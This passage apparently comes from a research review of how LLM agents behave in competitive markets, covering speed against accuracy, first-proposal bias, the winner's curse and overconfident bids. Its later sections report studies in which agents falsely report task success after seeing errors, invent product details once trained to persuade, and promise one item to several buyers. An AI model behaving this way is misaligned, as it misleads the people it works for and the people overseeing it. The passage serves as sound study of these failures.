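Newer models face the same trade-off. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on six kinds of video game that either paused for each response or kept running. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, took about 19 seconds per response. Jev, a decision model that scores a list of possible actions instead of writing out its reasoning, took about half a second. When the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100, while Jev averaged 13.51.

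The quickest models did not do best either. Clef 27B, another decision model, took 0.65 seconds and scored 16.34, while the smaller 9B version took 0.31 seconds and scored 7.66. As in the trading test, the smaller model's speed did not make up for its poor choices.

How long an agent should reason depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the time limit. Wen and colleagues varied both in three games. As they tightened the time limit, the score of an agent that planned at length fell from 0.92 to 0.05. When they made the games harder instead, the score of an agent that reacted at once fell from 0.89 to 0.15. They then ran the two together, letting the quick model read the slow one's unfinished plan. The combination scored 0.58 under the tightest time limit and 0.50 in the hardest games.

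An operator can also do the slow thinking before the race starts. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failed games and write instructions for it. Jev's average rose from 13.51 to 24.19, without help from the slower model during play. An operator whose agent repeatedly handles the same kinds of task could prepare it in a similar way.

Some of the loss under time pressure may come from how developers train agents. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) attributes agents' poor results to training environments that wait for them to act, and proposes training them in environments that don't wait. If that works, agents will lose less by answering faster.

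Answering faster may not lower quality at all when the choice is narrow. *System 1 agents* (2026) compared fast agents built on decision models with agents built on general language models. In head-to-head comparisons, the fast agents selected tools better in 76 pairs and worse in 5. One of them was faster and more accurate than the best general agent and used less energy. Picking a tool from a list is much simpler than repairing a checkout, though, so this result is weak evidence about longer tasks.

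### An auction with no prize for arriving first

When there is no penalty for answering slowly, more reasoning can bring large gains. Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, created Bazaar, a simulated market in which one language-model merchant competes with three simple programs for 24 customers. In each of roughly 80 rounds, every merchant submits a sealed offer to each customer, consisting of a product design and a price. The customer picks the offer it values most after subtracting the price. The merchants cannot see what customers want and must infer it from which offers win. All offers count as simultaneous, so a merchant gains nothing by answering quickly.

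GPT-5.4 earned $266 with its reasoning effort set to none, $821 at medium and $1,936 at high. Without reasoning, it mostly offered the wrong product or the wrong price, and missed $7,703 of profit in auctions it could have won. At high effort, it missed only $1,570 this way, but the profit it gave up by charging too little to customers it won rose from $3,054 to $5,058.

Other models gained less from extra reasoning, so its value depends on the model as well as the task. Claude Opus 4.6 earned between $2,570 and $2,976 at three settings, and Ahmed and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these results. An operator running Opus 4.6 could probably shorten its reasoning here without earning much less, while one running GPT-5.4 could not.

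A method that needs almost no computing time can also beat a moderate amount of reasoning. In the same market, Thompson sampling, a statistical rule that tries options in proportion to how likely each is to be best, earned $1,426, more than GPT-5.4 earned at medium effort.

Comparing Bazaar with the trading test cannot isolate the effect of rewarding speed, because the two also differ in task, models and opponents. Bazaar's customers are artificial, and its three competing programs always offer the same products and adjust only their prices.

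### Attempts that finish first are more often right

The strongest evidence against a simple trade-off between speed and accuracy comes from running one model several times on the same problem. In *First Finish Search*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) started four attempts at once, took the answer from whichever finished first and stopped the rest. They used 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, divided into three sets. A single attempt by DeepSeek-R1 averaged 67.2% across the sets. The first of four attempts to finish averaged 82.2%, and the last averaged 61.1%. Taking the first answer also shortened the wait by about a quarter, but used roughly three times as much computing.

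Agarwal and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. Let α be the share of attempts that are correct, f(x) the density of correct attempts at length x, and g(x) the density of incorrect ones. Then

P(correct | length x) = α·f(x) / [α·f(x) + (1 − α)·g(x)]

For a smaller version of R1, correct attempts averaged 7,200 tokens (standard deviation 4,800) and incorrect ones 15,400 (standard deviation 6,000). If half of all attempts are correct and lengths within each group are normally distributed, an attempt of 7,800 tokens is right about 73% of the time and one of 15,000 tokens about 25%.

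These averages combine easy and hard problems. Models take longer and make more errors on hard problems, so differences in difficulty explain some of the gap. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) controlled for difficulty by comparing 20 attempts at each question. In the most extreme case, one of Nvidia's Nemotron models got 63.4% of contest mathematics questions right when scored on its shortest attempt at each, 47.7% on a random attempt and 28.9% on the longest. On graduate-level science questions, the shortest attempt beat a random one by at most four points, and for R1 it did slightly worse.

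Attempts seem to run long because something has gone wrong. Hassid and colleagues found that incorrect attempts changed direction more often. According to *Know When to Stop* (2026), incorrect attempts also contain more repeated calculations and contradictions than correct ones of the same length. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports the same link between long reasoning and errors in Qwen3-8B, a newer model.

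Some models were exceptions in the tests by Agarwal and colleagues. The last attempt by Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus was at least as accurate as the first on all four sets of questions. Taking DeepSeek-V3's first attempt lowered accuracy on two sets and raised it on the other two.

An attempt can also be too short. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that performance often follows an inverted U as reasoning gets longer. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found this shape on questions that a model answers correctly between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Accuracy peaked near the usual length of a correct answer and fell when attempts were much shorter. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference. These findings are compatible with the success of first finishers, which usually aren't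 especially short. For the smaller version of R1, the first of four attempts to finish averaged 7,800 tokens, close to the 7,200 of a typical correct attempt.

A short time limit would not suit every task. Hassid and colleagues found that models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on hard questions as on easy ones. A limit set for the easy questions would cut off many correct attempts at the hard ones.

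### Why the fastest rival is a different matter

Attempts by one model share the same parameters, precision and instructions, so they finish at different times mostly by chance, for instance because one of them tried an approach that failed. Rival agents' finishing times also differ because their operators made different choices. If one operator picks a small model and skips the tests, its agent will finish first whether or not its reasoning went well.

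Suppose a careful agent is right 80% of the time and takes 6 minutes when right and 14 when wrong, while a hasty agent is right 50% of the time and takes 1 minute when right and 3 when wrong. If a requester runs four independent attempts by the careful agent and takes the first answer, it will be right 99.8% of the time, because correct attempts finish sooner and all four would have to be wrong for the first to be wrong. But if the requester runs one attempt by each agent and takes the first answer, it will always come from the hasty agent and be right half the time.

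Pan and colleagues' games fit this example, because the model that answered first was usually the weaker player when the games waited for answers. But in the tool-selection results, the faster agents were also more accurate. A requester who takes the fastest agent's answer is therefore relying on a link between speed and ability that may not hold for the task.

Speed also becomes a worse sign of quality once operators aim for it. He and colleagues trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, minus a penalty proportional to length. The 4B model's answers at first became shorter while staying accurate. With further training they grew longer again, mainly because the incorrect ones did. He and colleagues suspect that the pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to complete a valid solution. Their experiment didn't include competing agents, but an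 operator who trained an agent to win races would apply much the same pressure.

A race can still improve answers if operators run more attempts in parallel instead of using weaker models. On problems like those in the AIME, an operator can submit the first attempt to finish, without having to recognise which is best.

### The missing experiment

Searches of recent papers found no 2026 experiment that varies the reward for speed among competing language-model agents and measures their accuracy. Wen and colleagues varied time pressure, but without competing agents. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) increased the rivalry between debating models, which made them boast more, but did not time them. Kang and colleagues tested competing agents under time pressure, but varied the agents' speed rather than the reward for speed.

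The contests run by Zhou and colleagues come closest to a race to respond. Their scoring system penalizes each second at an adjustable rate, which they set to zero for contests between different models because network delays at the companies hosting the models would have made timing unfair. Even without a time penalty, the more careful agent usually lost. GPT-5-Codex rarely submitted a wrong solution and had the highest single score, but Gemini 2.5 Pro won 70% of the contests by attempting more problems.

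Raising the coefficient step by step, with the same agents and problems on equal hardware, would show how a time penalty affects correctness. A full test would also need a reward for finishing first, because the coefficient penalises agents for their own time regardless of when their rivals finish. Tiokhin and Derex ran that kind of comparison with students guessing the colours of tiles, and a version for agents would need little more than problems with hidden tests.

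## When the requester takes the first acceptable offer

Sellers benefit from racing only if requesters reward speed. Many requesters will be AI agents that shop or hire on a person's behalf, and an agent that accepts the first suitable offer gives sellers a reason to race even without a rule about speed. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study of a simulated market built at Microsoft, reported this tendency, called first-proposal bias. The agents tested heavily favoured early offers, but it is less clear whether their customers got worse deals as a result.

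### How the simulated market works

Each customer wants one to three items from a restaurant or a home-improvement contractor, along with one or two extras such as outdoor seating. One AI agent acts for each customer and another for each business. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase takes four steps:

1. The customer's agent searches and receives a list of businesses with short descriptions.
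2. It messages the businesses it chooses, to ask about items, prices and extras.
3. Their agents reply and may send order proposals, which list items, quantities and prices.
4. The customer's agent pays for a proposal.

Replies can arrive at different times. Once the first proposal is in, the customer's agent can pay immediately or check again for others.

The study scores each purchase by its utility to the customer:

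U = V · F − P

Here P is the price paid, and F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if it doesn't. V, the value of a fulfilled request, is twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $20 on average, V is $40, so a customer who pays $18 and gets everything they asked for gains $22. A customer who pays $18 at a restaurant without the requested outdoor seating loses $18. The agent knows the average price and is instructed to find a business that meets every requirement at the lowest price.

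Bansal and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. They also tested three smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3-14b and Qwen3-4b.

### Early listings and early offers

One test returned three identical businesses in each search and changed only their order. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4b chose the last position 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

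A second test looked at the order in which proposals arrived, and here nearly every model strongly preferred the first. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* web page gives these shares:

| Customer's agent | Chose first proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4b | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
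| GPT-OSS-20b | 80.0% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Qwen3-14b scored zero for all three proposals, probably because it often stopped before paying anyone. The weakest bias was GPT-4.1's when hiring contractors, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that responds first. All the published shares are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model made only about 15 choices. The ratio is therefore imprecise, because a share of 6.7% would be a single choice. But the bias is too large to be chance. An agent picking at random among three proposals would have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of choosing the first at least 13 times out of 15.

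The leading models had no such preference in search results, so they probably don't just favour whatever appears first in their text. Search results arrive all at once, whereas an agent can pay for the first proposal before it sees a second. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents settle for the first acceptable offer without really comparing. The shares alone can't confirm this, because an agent that read all three proposals and preferred the earliest would produce the same numbers. A market rule that holds back all offers until a deadline would stop an agent from paying too soon, but it might not help an agent that favours the earliest of the offers it has read.

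The cause may also lie partly in the software around the model. The study used a simple, common design in which the agent repeatedly looks at the latest result and chooses an action. When that result is a suitable proposal, paying for it is an obvious next action. Without changing the model, an operator could program the agent to wait for a set number of replies before it can pay.

### Whether customers lost anything

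The paper's abstract refers to an advantage for "response speed over quality". A test can show this advantage only if it includes slower offers that are better than the fast one. Bansal and colleagues say that the businesses in the list-order test were identical, but they don't say whether the proposals in the arrival test differed in price or in how well they met the request.

If the proposals were identical, the customer lost nothing by taking the first and saved time, so GPT-4o's score of 100% would reflect sensible behaviour. The test would show that speed decides between equal offers, which is enough to make businesses with similar offers race, but it wouldn't show any loss of quality.

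If the proposals differed, the loss depends on how they differed. For the $20 order above, a customer who accepts a $22 offer just before an $18 offer arrives loses $4. But if the $22 offer lacks something the customer required and the $18 offer doesn't, the customer loses the $22 and misses a gain of $22, for a total loss of $44. In this market, an agent that hurries loses far more by failing to check an offer than by failing to compare prices.

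The main experiments offer indirect evidence, because prices and extras did vary there. In one condition, the search gave each agent the three businesses that best matched the request. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare (the sum of all customers' utilities) and beat a hypothetical shopper who picks at random among the businesses that meet every requirement. An agent that always took the first suitable offer should do only about as well as that random shopper, unless cheaper businesses replied sooner. Either the agents paid attention to price, or the search had already narrowed the choice to cheap businesses. In both cases, first-proposal bias can't have reduced these customers' welfare much.

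The businesses' agents never learned from their results, so the study could not show whether sellers would respond to the bias by getting faster. They would have good reason to, because with Gemini's shares, a business that moved from second place to first would make 13 times as many sales. Bansal and colleagues expect businesses to spend on faster responses instead of better products. A quick reply doesn't change the food a restaurant serves, so the damage would come from that shift in spending. The damage would be more direct if the offer were itself the finished work, like the patch for the online shop.

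### More search results, worse purchases

The study also varied how many businesses each search returned, from three to 100. A longer list should help an agent find a better deal, yet welfare fell. The drop was 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Sonnet 4. Microsoft gives rounded figures for the market with 100 customers, in which the highest possible welfare was about $2,200:

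| Customer's agent | Welfare, 3 results | Welfare, 100 results | Messages per customer, 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | $1,700 | 5–10 |
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | $1,450 | 5–10 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | $1,700 | $1,350 | over 110 |
| GPT-5 | $2,000 | $1,100 | about 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | $600 | 10–15 |

For GPT-5, the $1,100 comes from Microsoft's chart and agrees with the 44% drop, although the accompanying text puts the figure at $1,400.

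Bansal and colleagues tentatively suggest an explanation involving first-proposal bias. An agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses has more text to work through, and the first proposals it gets are more likely to be poor. If it also tends to accept early proposals, it will make bad purchases more often.

This could be part of what happened to GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which sent more messages as the lists grew, but it fits the other models less well. GPT-4o chose the first proposal every time in Microsoft's figures, yet its welfare fell the least. Sonnet 4's welfare fell the most, even though it sent roughly the same number of messages at every list length. Microsoft reports that Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted. Whom the agent contacts therefore seems to matter more than how soon it accepts. An agent that writes only to suitable businesses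 can accept the first reply and lose little welfare.

To separate the two causes, an experiment would have to make the same agent wait for every reply at each list length and compare its purchases with those it makes when it can pay early. The study did not include that comparison.

### When accepting early is sensible

Taking an early offer is a mistake only if a better one is likely to arrive soon enough to be worth the wait. In an invented example, offers arrive once a second, and the requester can see the quality of each. Quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, regardless of when the offer arrives. Each second of waiting is as bad for the requester as a 0.01 drop in quality.

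| Rule | Average quality accepted | Average wait | Quality minus waiting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first offer | 0.50 | 1 second | 0.49 |
| Take the best offer in ten seconds | 0.91 | 10 seconds | 0.81 |
| Take the first offer above 0.50 | 0.75 | 2 seconds | 0.73 |
| Take the first offer above 0.86 | 0.93 | 7 seconds | 0.86 |
| Take the first offer above 0.99 | 0.995 | 100 seconds | about 0 |

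The best of n offers has an average quality of n/(n + 1), so a ten-second window yields 10/11 minus 0.10, or 0.81. No other fixed window does noticeably better. A requester does better still by setting a minimum quality, b, and accepting the first offer that exceeds it. The next offer will exceed b with probability 1 − b, and by (1 − b)/2 on average if it does. The best minimum is the one at which this expected gain equals the cost of another second:

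(1 − b)²/2 = 0.01

This gives b = 0.86. The requester stops at once if the first offer is excellent and keeps waiting if it is poor, whereas a fixed window makes it wait ten seconds either way. Any minimum from about 0.69 to 0.93 beats the ten-second window, so the value doesn't have to be exact.

A requester following this rule would accept the first offer only 14% of the time. If it expected three offers and took the best of them when none exceeded 0.86, it would end up with the first about 35% of the time. Shares of 60% to 100% are well above that, so they would suggest poor choices if the proposals in the Microsoft test varied this much in quality.

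The best minimum also depends on how urgent the task is. If each second of waiting reduces the requester's payoff by 0.1, the best minimum falls to 0.55. If each second reduces it by 0.5, the requester should take whatever comes first. A person who asks an agent to book dinner for next week loses almost nothing by waiting another minute. An agent that pays for the first proposal is therefore treating the request as far more urgent than it is.

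Waiting also helps only if the requester can tell good offers from bad ones. A requester who couldn't would net 0.40 by waiting ten seconds and picking one, compared with 0.49 for taking the first. Real agents fall between guessing and perfect judgement. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of the company's employees after a short chat about what each person liked to read. An agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's own on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the illustration, a requester who picked the better of two offers 61% of the time would get an average quality of 0.54, compared with 0.67 for perfect judgement and 0.50 for taking the first offer. An agent like this would gain more from learning what its user wants than from collecting more offers. False claims by sellers would make its judgement worse.

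The illustration also assumes that sellers don't react to the rule. A seller who knows that the minimum is 0.86 gains nothing from offering more, as with the online shop's tests. If every seller who would have exceeded 0.86 offered exactly that, the requester would net only 0.79, slightly less than with the ten-second window. Under the window, a better offer has a better chance of winning, so sellers have a reason to keep improving. If sellers rush to be first, the earliest offers will be worse than average, and the requester will lose more by taking the first one than the table shows.

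### Newer models: list order and bargaining

The models in the Microsoft study are all from 2025 or earlier. Studies from 2026 have tested newer models, but most looked at the order of options in a list or at how quickly two parties reach a deal.

In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between two or three New York hotels in 3,600 booking tasks, each shown in two orders. Five small open models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, picked the hotel listed earlier 88% to 100% of the time. The hotels differed in price, rating and location, so these models were ignoring differences that mattered to the customer. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to such differences, though some still favoured one position. Mistral-Nemo 12B chose the earlier hotel 80.7% of the time, while the larger Qwen3 models did so about 20% of the time.

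Kireyev presents this check as a test for the same kind of problem as first-proposal bias. But each model saw all its options in one prompt, so it could not act before the last one arrived. The results therefore concern only the effect of list order, and they agree with the Microsoft finding that more capable models mostly resist that effect. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measured how much extra AI shoppers will pay because of marketing cues, also found a strong bias towards the first option.

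*PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) found that some language models settle hastily when bargaining. In each negotiation, a model had up to five rounds to sell optional car features to a simulated buyer with a hidden spending limit. DeepSeek V4 Flash finished in the first round in 7,408 of 7,500 negotiations, Kimi K2.6 in all 7,500, and Qwen3.6 Plus in 7,489. They made a sale in over 99% of negotiations, mostly because they asked so little that the buyer agreed at once.

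This haste reduced the models' earnings. The best of the three earned an average of $6,749 per negotiation, barely more than a program that made random moves. A simple rule that opened with a high price and gradually lowered it earned $14,774, although it closed only 73% of its sales. Giving DeepSeek V4 Flash a more detailed description of the task cut its profit to $4,143. A larger DeepSeek model with reasoning switched on also finished all 100 of its negotiations in the first round.

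These sellers were too eager to close a deal, but each had only one buyer, so they were not choosing an early offer over a later competing one. The same eagerness could lead a buying agent to accept the first proposal it gets, though *PrefBench* did not test this.

Language models can also settle too late. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), pairs of agents bargaining over supply-chain deals took about three rounds to agree, while an ideal negotiator needed between 1 and 1.5. The agents reached a deal over 98% of the time and captured about 95% of the possible gains, but only about two thirds after accounting for the cost of delay. A general tendency to hurry therefore doesn't explain first-proposal bias well, and how long agents hold out seems to depend on the task and the experimental setup.

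Arrival order did matter in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), in which agents posted offers to buy and sell. The first offer influenced later ones, even from traders on the other side of the market, who were free to ignore it. If a seller opened with a high price, for instance, buyers' first bids would tend to cluster around it. A fast seller might therefore shift prices in its favour before anyone accepts an offer. This advantage is separate from first-proposal bias, which affects the choice among offers.

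None of these 2026 studies repeats Microsoft's arrival test, so it is unknown whether the newest models still take the first proposal. A better version of the test would use proposals that differ in price and fit by known amounts and let each one arrive first equally often, much as *PriceBench* swaps the order of its hotels. It would also vary the time between arrivals and record whether the agent paid before the later proposals came in. Researchers could then use the utility formula to calculate, in dollars, how much customers lose when their agents don't wait.

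## What agents promise in order to win a task

In many marketplaces, an agent must state a price or its chance of success before starting the work. The requester then picks a winner based largely on these promises. If early bids have an advantage, agents have less time to examine the task before committing, and the requester has less time to examine the bids. Such markets can suffer from the winner's curse and adverse selection, and haste can make both worse.

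### The winner's curse

Suppose the online shop invites fixed-price bids from five agents instead of offering $40. A proper repair would cost any of them $20 in computing, but none of them knows that. Each agent's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within w dollars of the true cost. Each adds $3 for profit and bids the total, and the shop takes the lowest bid. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest of them is not. With n bidders it averages

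20 − w · (n − 1)/(n + 1)

| Estimates fall within | Lowest of five estimates | Winning bid | Winner's profit on a proper repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 of the true cost | $18 | $21 | $1 |
| $6 | $16 | $19 | −$1 |
| $12 | $12 | $15 | −$5 |

This is an example of the winner's curse, in which the winning bid tends to come from the bidder that most underestimates the cost of the work. An agent that reads the shop's code before bidding might estimate the cost to within $3, while one that reads only the task's title might be off by $12. The loss grows with the number of bidders. With twenty agents that read only the title, the lowest estimate averages about $9.

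Haste also helps an agent win. If a hasty agent's estimates fall within $12 of the true cost and those of four careful agents fall within $3, the hasty agent wins 42% of the time and each careful agent about 14%. The hasty agent wins more often because its estimates, though no lower on average, are more often extremely low. It loses an average of $3.85 on each task it wins.

An agent that understood the problem could raise its bids to compensate. When all five estimates fall within $12, adding another $8 would cancel the average error. But if only one agent does this, it wins fewer than 3% of the auctions, so it avoids losses mainly because it rarely gets work.

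An agent that wins by bidding too low may skimp on the work. Suppose writing a patch costs $12 and testing it costs $8. At a price of $15, an agent that does both loses $5, while one that skips the tests makes $3. Skipping them saves $8 at any price, so an unscrupulous operator is just as tempted when the bid covers both costs. The low bid matters more for an operator that refuses to spend more than it earns, because its agent has only $3 left for testing and runs out of money less than halfway through.

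The curse is weaker when agents' actual costs differ, because a low bid may then come from an agent that can do the job cheaply. But the example optimistically assumes that estimates are right on average. In *MarketBench*, all six models underestimated how many tokens they would need for software repairs. GPT-5.2-pro used about 1.5 times its forecast and Gemini 3 Pro about 31 times.

### How careful bidders leave the market

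Adverse selection can occur even if every agent knows its costs exactly. Suppose a careful patch costs an agent $20 and is worth $26 to the shop, while a careless one costs $6 and is worth $10. The shop cannot tell them apart, so it will pay no more than the average patch is worth, which is $18 if half of the bidders are careful. Careful agents can't cover their costs at that price, so they stop bidding and only careless patches are left. In this example, careful agents stay only if they make up at least five eighths of the bidders.

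A requester can prevent this by finding out which agents are careful, but that takes time. If it must choose within seconds, it has to treat similar bids alike. A requester whose agent has first-proposal bias may not compare bids at all.

The simulated job market that Chiu and colleagues built has the conditions for adverse selection, because clients see an agent's price and reputation but not its skill. In each of 100 rounds, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve its skills. Five of the eight language models tested show how much bidding styles differed:

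| Model | Win rate | Winning price as share of budget | Reputation (out of 5) | Rounds spent training | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.6% | 55% | 3.34 | 2.9% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5 | 58.9% | 74% | 2.80 | 1.9% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.1% | 87% | 2.90 | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 73% | 3.36 | 13.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.6% | 86% | 2.68 | 0.0% | 3.7% |

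These results only partly fit the theory. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained the most and had the best reputation of the eight models, yet four others took a larger share of the market. GPT-5 had the second-largest market share and the second-lowest reputation. The cheapest bidder, GPT-OSS-120B, had a reputation almost as good as Gemini's, so low prices did not always mean poor work.

When the platform revealed each round's winning prices, agents undercut one another and, as a result, trained less. Across several versions of the market, winning bids late in the simulation averaged 61% of the budget when prices were revealed and 71% when they were sealed. Bids in this market contain no claims about quality, and response time plays no part, so the simulation cannot show whether hurried agents would exaggerate.

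### Honest overestimates

An agent's false promise may be an honest overestimate, a careless claim or a lie. An agent overestimates honestly when it reports its real forecast and the forecast is too high, as may happen when it says "I can fix this for $15." It makes a careless claim when it states something as fact without checking, such as "This won't affect refunds" when it never looked at refunds. It lies when it contradicts what it has already found out, such as by saying "All tests passed" when it has just seen one fail. Researchers can't observe a language model's real forecast directly, so they compare its claims with its decisions or with the information it had.

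In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, and the researchers chose tasks so that it could solve about half of them. Before each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. All the models were overconfident, but their decisions were roughly rational given the chances they stated. This suggests the overestimates were honest, because a model that inflated its forecasts to look good should have declined some contracts that were worth accepting according to those forecasts.

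Experience helped some models more than others. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon accepted only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even.

Newer models are also overconfident on harder work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then gave each finished patch to another copy of the same model and asked how likely the patch was to be correct. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts averaged 77%, but only 22% of its patches worked. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts averaged 73% against a success rate of 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 61% against 27%.

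This study gives only limited support to the assumption in the winner's-curse example that hasty estimates are noisier. Given one success and one failure, forecasts made before any work began ranked the success higher 53% to 64% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Forecasts made after reading the finished patch were no better at telling successes from failures. They ranked the success higher 51% to 58% of the time, which is slightly worse, though the difference could be chance.

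Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs first brought its forecasts closer to the true success rates. For Claude, the average gap fell from 37 to 24 percentage points. This review took about 23 steps instead of 13 and cost more than twice as much, so a hurried agent would probably skip it. The review also needs a finished patch, so it cannot help an agent that must bid before starting.

Agents seem especially bad at predicting how a particular attempt will go. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the confidence of small, untrained agents helped separate easy tasks from hard ones, but at the first step it barely separated successful from failed attempts at the same task.

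### When overconfidence wins

*MarketBench* shows how much an honest error can affect who gets the work. Each model's bid was the lowest price at which it expected to break even:

bid = [c + 2(1 − p)] / p

Here c is the forecast token cost, p is the model's forecast chance of success, and $2 is the penalty for failure. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each solved 80.6% of the tasks, but Gemini's average forecast was 92.9% and GPT-5.2's was 63.2%. If token costs are ignored, those averages give bids of about $0.15 and $1.16, while an accurate forecast would have given $0.48.

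Each bid won if it was below a price limit drawn at random between $0 and $1, regardless of the other bids. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although they were equally good at the work. Gemini earned about 30 cents per task, less than the 35 cents it had forecast but more than any other model. An operator would therefore have had little financial reason to correct Gemini's overconfidence.

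When the six models later competed directly for 50 tasks, Gemini's aggressive bids crowded out better-suited models. That market solved 23 tasks, compared with 27 when another model assigned the work. An earlier run of the same market had solved 29, so the difference could be chance. When each model received a summary of its past results before bidding, the market solved 28. Requesters can also correct agents' forecasts. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) adjusts agents' stated confidence using past results before auctioning parts of a task. Scoring auctions, deposits and reputation systems can also make overclaiming less profitable.

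Reputation may explain why better self-assessment seemed to help agents in the simulated job market. Chiu and colleagues added instructions telling agents to compare their public reputation with how competitive they actually were. Across different combinations of instructions, agents given this one averaged 14.8% of the market, compared with 10.2% for those without it. The experiment didn't measure whether the agents' forecasts became more accurate.

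### Praise and invented details

A claim too vague to check can also win work. AI agents often choose tools, such as a weather service, from directories where providers write their own descriptions. In *Advertising to Agents*, a preregistered study (one with its hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance), Wang (2026) had agents choose between two listings. Some listings contained up to four kinds of praise, such as calling a tool "world-class" or popular with developers. A script checked that the praise contained no numbers or words about what the tool could do.

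All four kinds together raised a tool's selection rate by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. One superlative had about as much effect as a verifiable specification, such as the resolution of a forecast.

Neither model chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, even when it was praised. But when a tool's numeric limit was too small for the job, praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. For instance, an agent might pick a praised email service that could reach only three of 120 recipients. Wang made this comparison after seeing the data, and the main results are provisional until independent raters have assessed the praise. Larger models may be less affected by praise. In an earlier exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured sales-heavy listings less than the other four models did.

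Training an agent to win could teach it to exaggerate if praise helps it win. *Moloch's Bargain* examines this concern. El and Zou had two small models write competing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, then trained the models on the texts that simulated audiences chose. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the training rewards whatever persuades the audience, whether or not it is true.

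The percentages reported from this study are relative increases, and the absolute changes are smaller. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing was from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. The test set had 1,024 products, so with one pitch per product that is about 23 misleading pitches before training and 27 after, a difference that chance could easily produce. The clearest increase was in one model's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, but for the other model it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, which supports a general increase, but the study is weak evidence about the size of the effect in sales.

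### Deliberate falsehoods

To identify a lie, researchers have to know what information the agent had. In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models tasks in which the agent could see the true outcome. In one, the agent tries to download an aircraft maintenance record, gets a missing-file error, and then has to write a status report. If it reports a successful download, overconfidence alone can't explain the false report, because the agent had already received the error.

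Xu and colleagues wrote two versions of each task, one neutral and one with an added reason or opportunity to deceive. In tool-use tasks, the models deceived in 2% to 24% of neutral cases and 27% to 81% of cases with the addition. GPT 5.6-Sol's rate rose from 2.2% to 36.8%, and Claude Opus 5's from 9.3% to 36.0%. Some of the additions come close to asking for a lie. In the maintenance task, the added text says that users can't review the files and tells the agent to "just return the download location". Part of the increase may therefore reflect obedience rather than an agent's own decision to deceive in order to succeed.

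### What deadlines do to honesty

The studies closest to a race have linked deadlines to careless promises, but none shows that rewarding speed makes agents lie. Most evidence on dishonesty comes from studies of competition or pressure in general.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets in which 100 agents traded goods. It gave 20 of the agents either ordinary instructions or additional targets of at least three sales within five simulated days and two purchases within three days. Across five models and three markets, attempts to promise the same item to several buyers rose by 51% under the targets, from 71 to 107, with increases for all five models. The number of agreed sales rose by only 18%.

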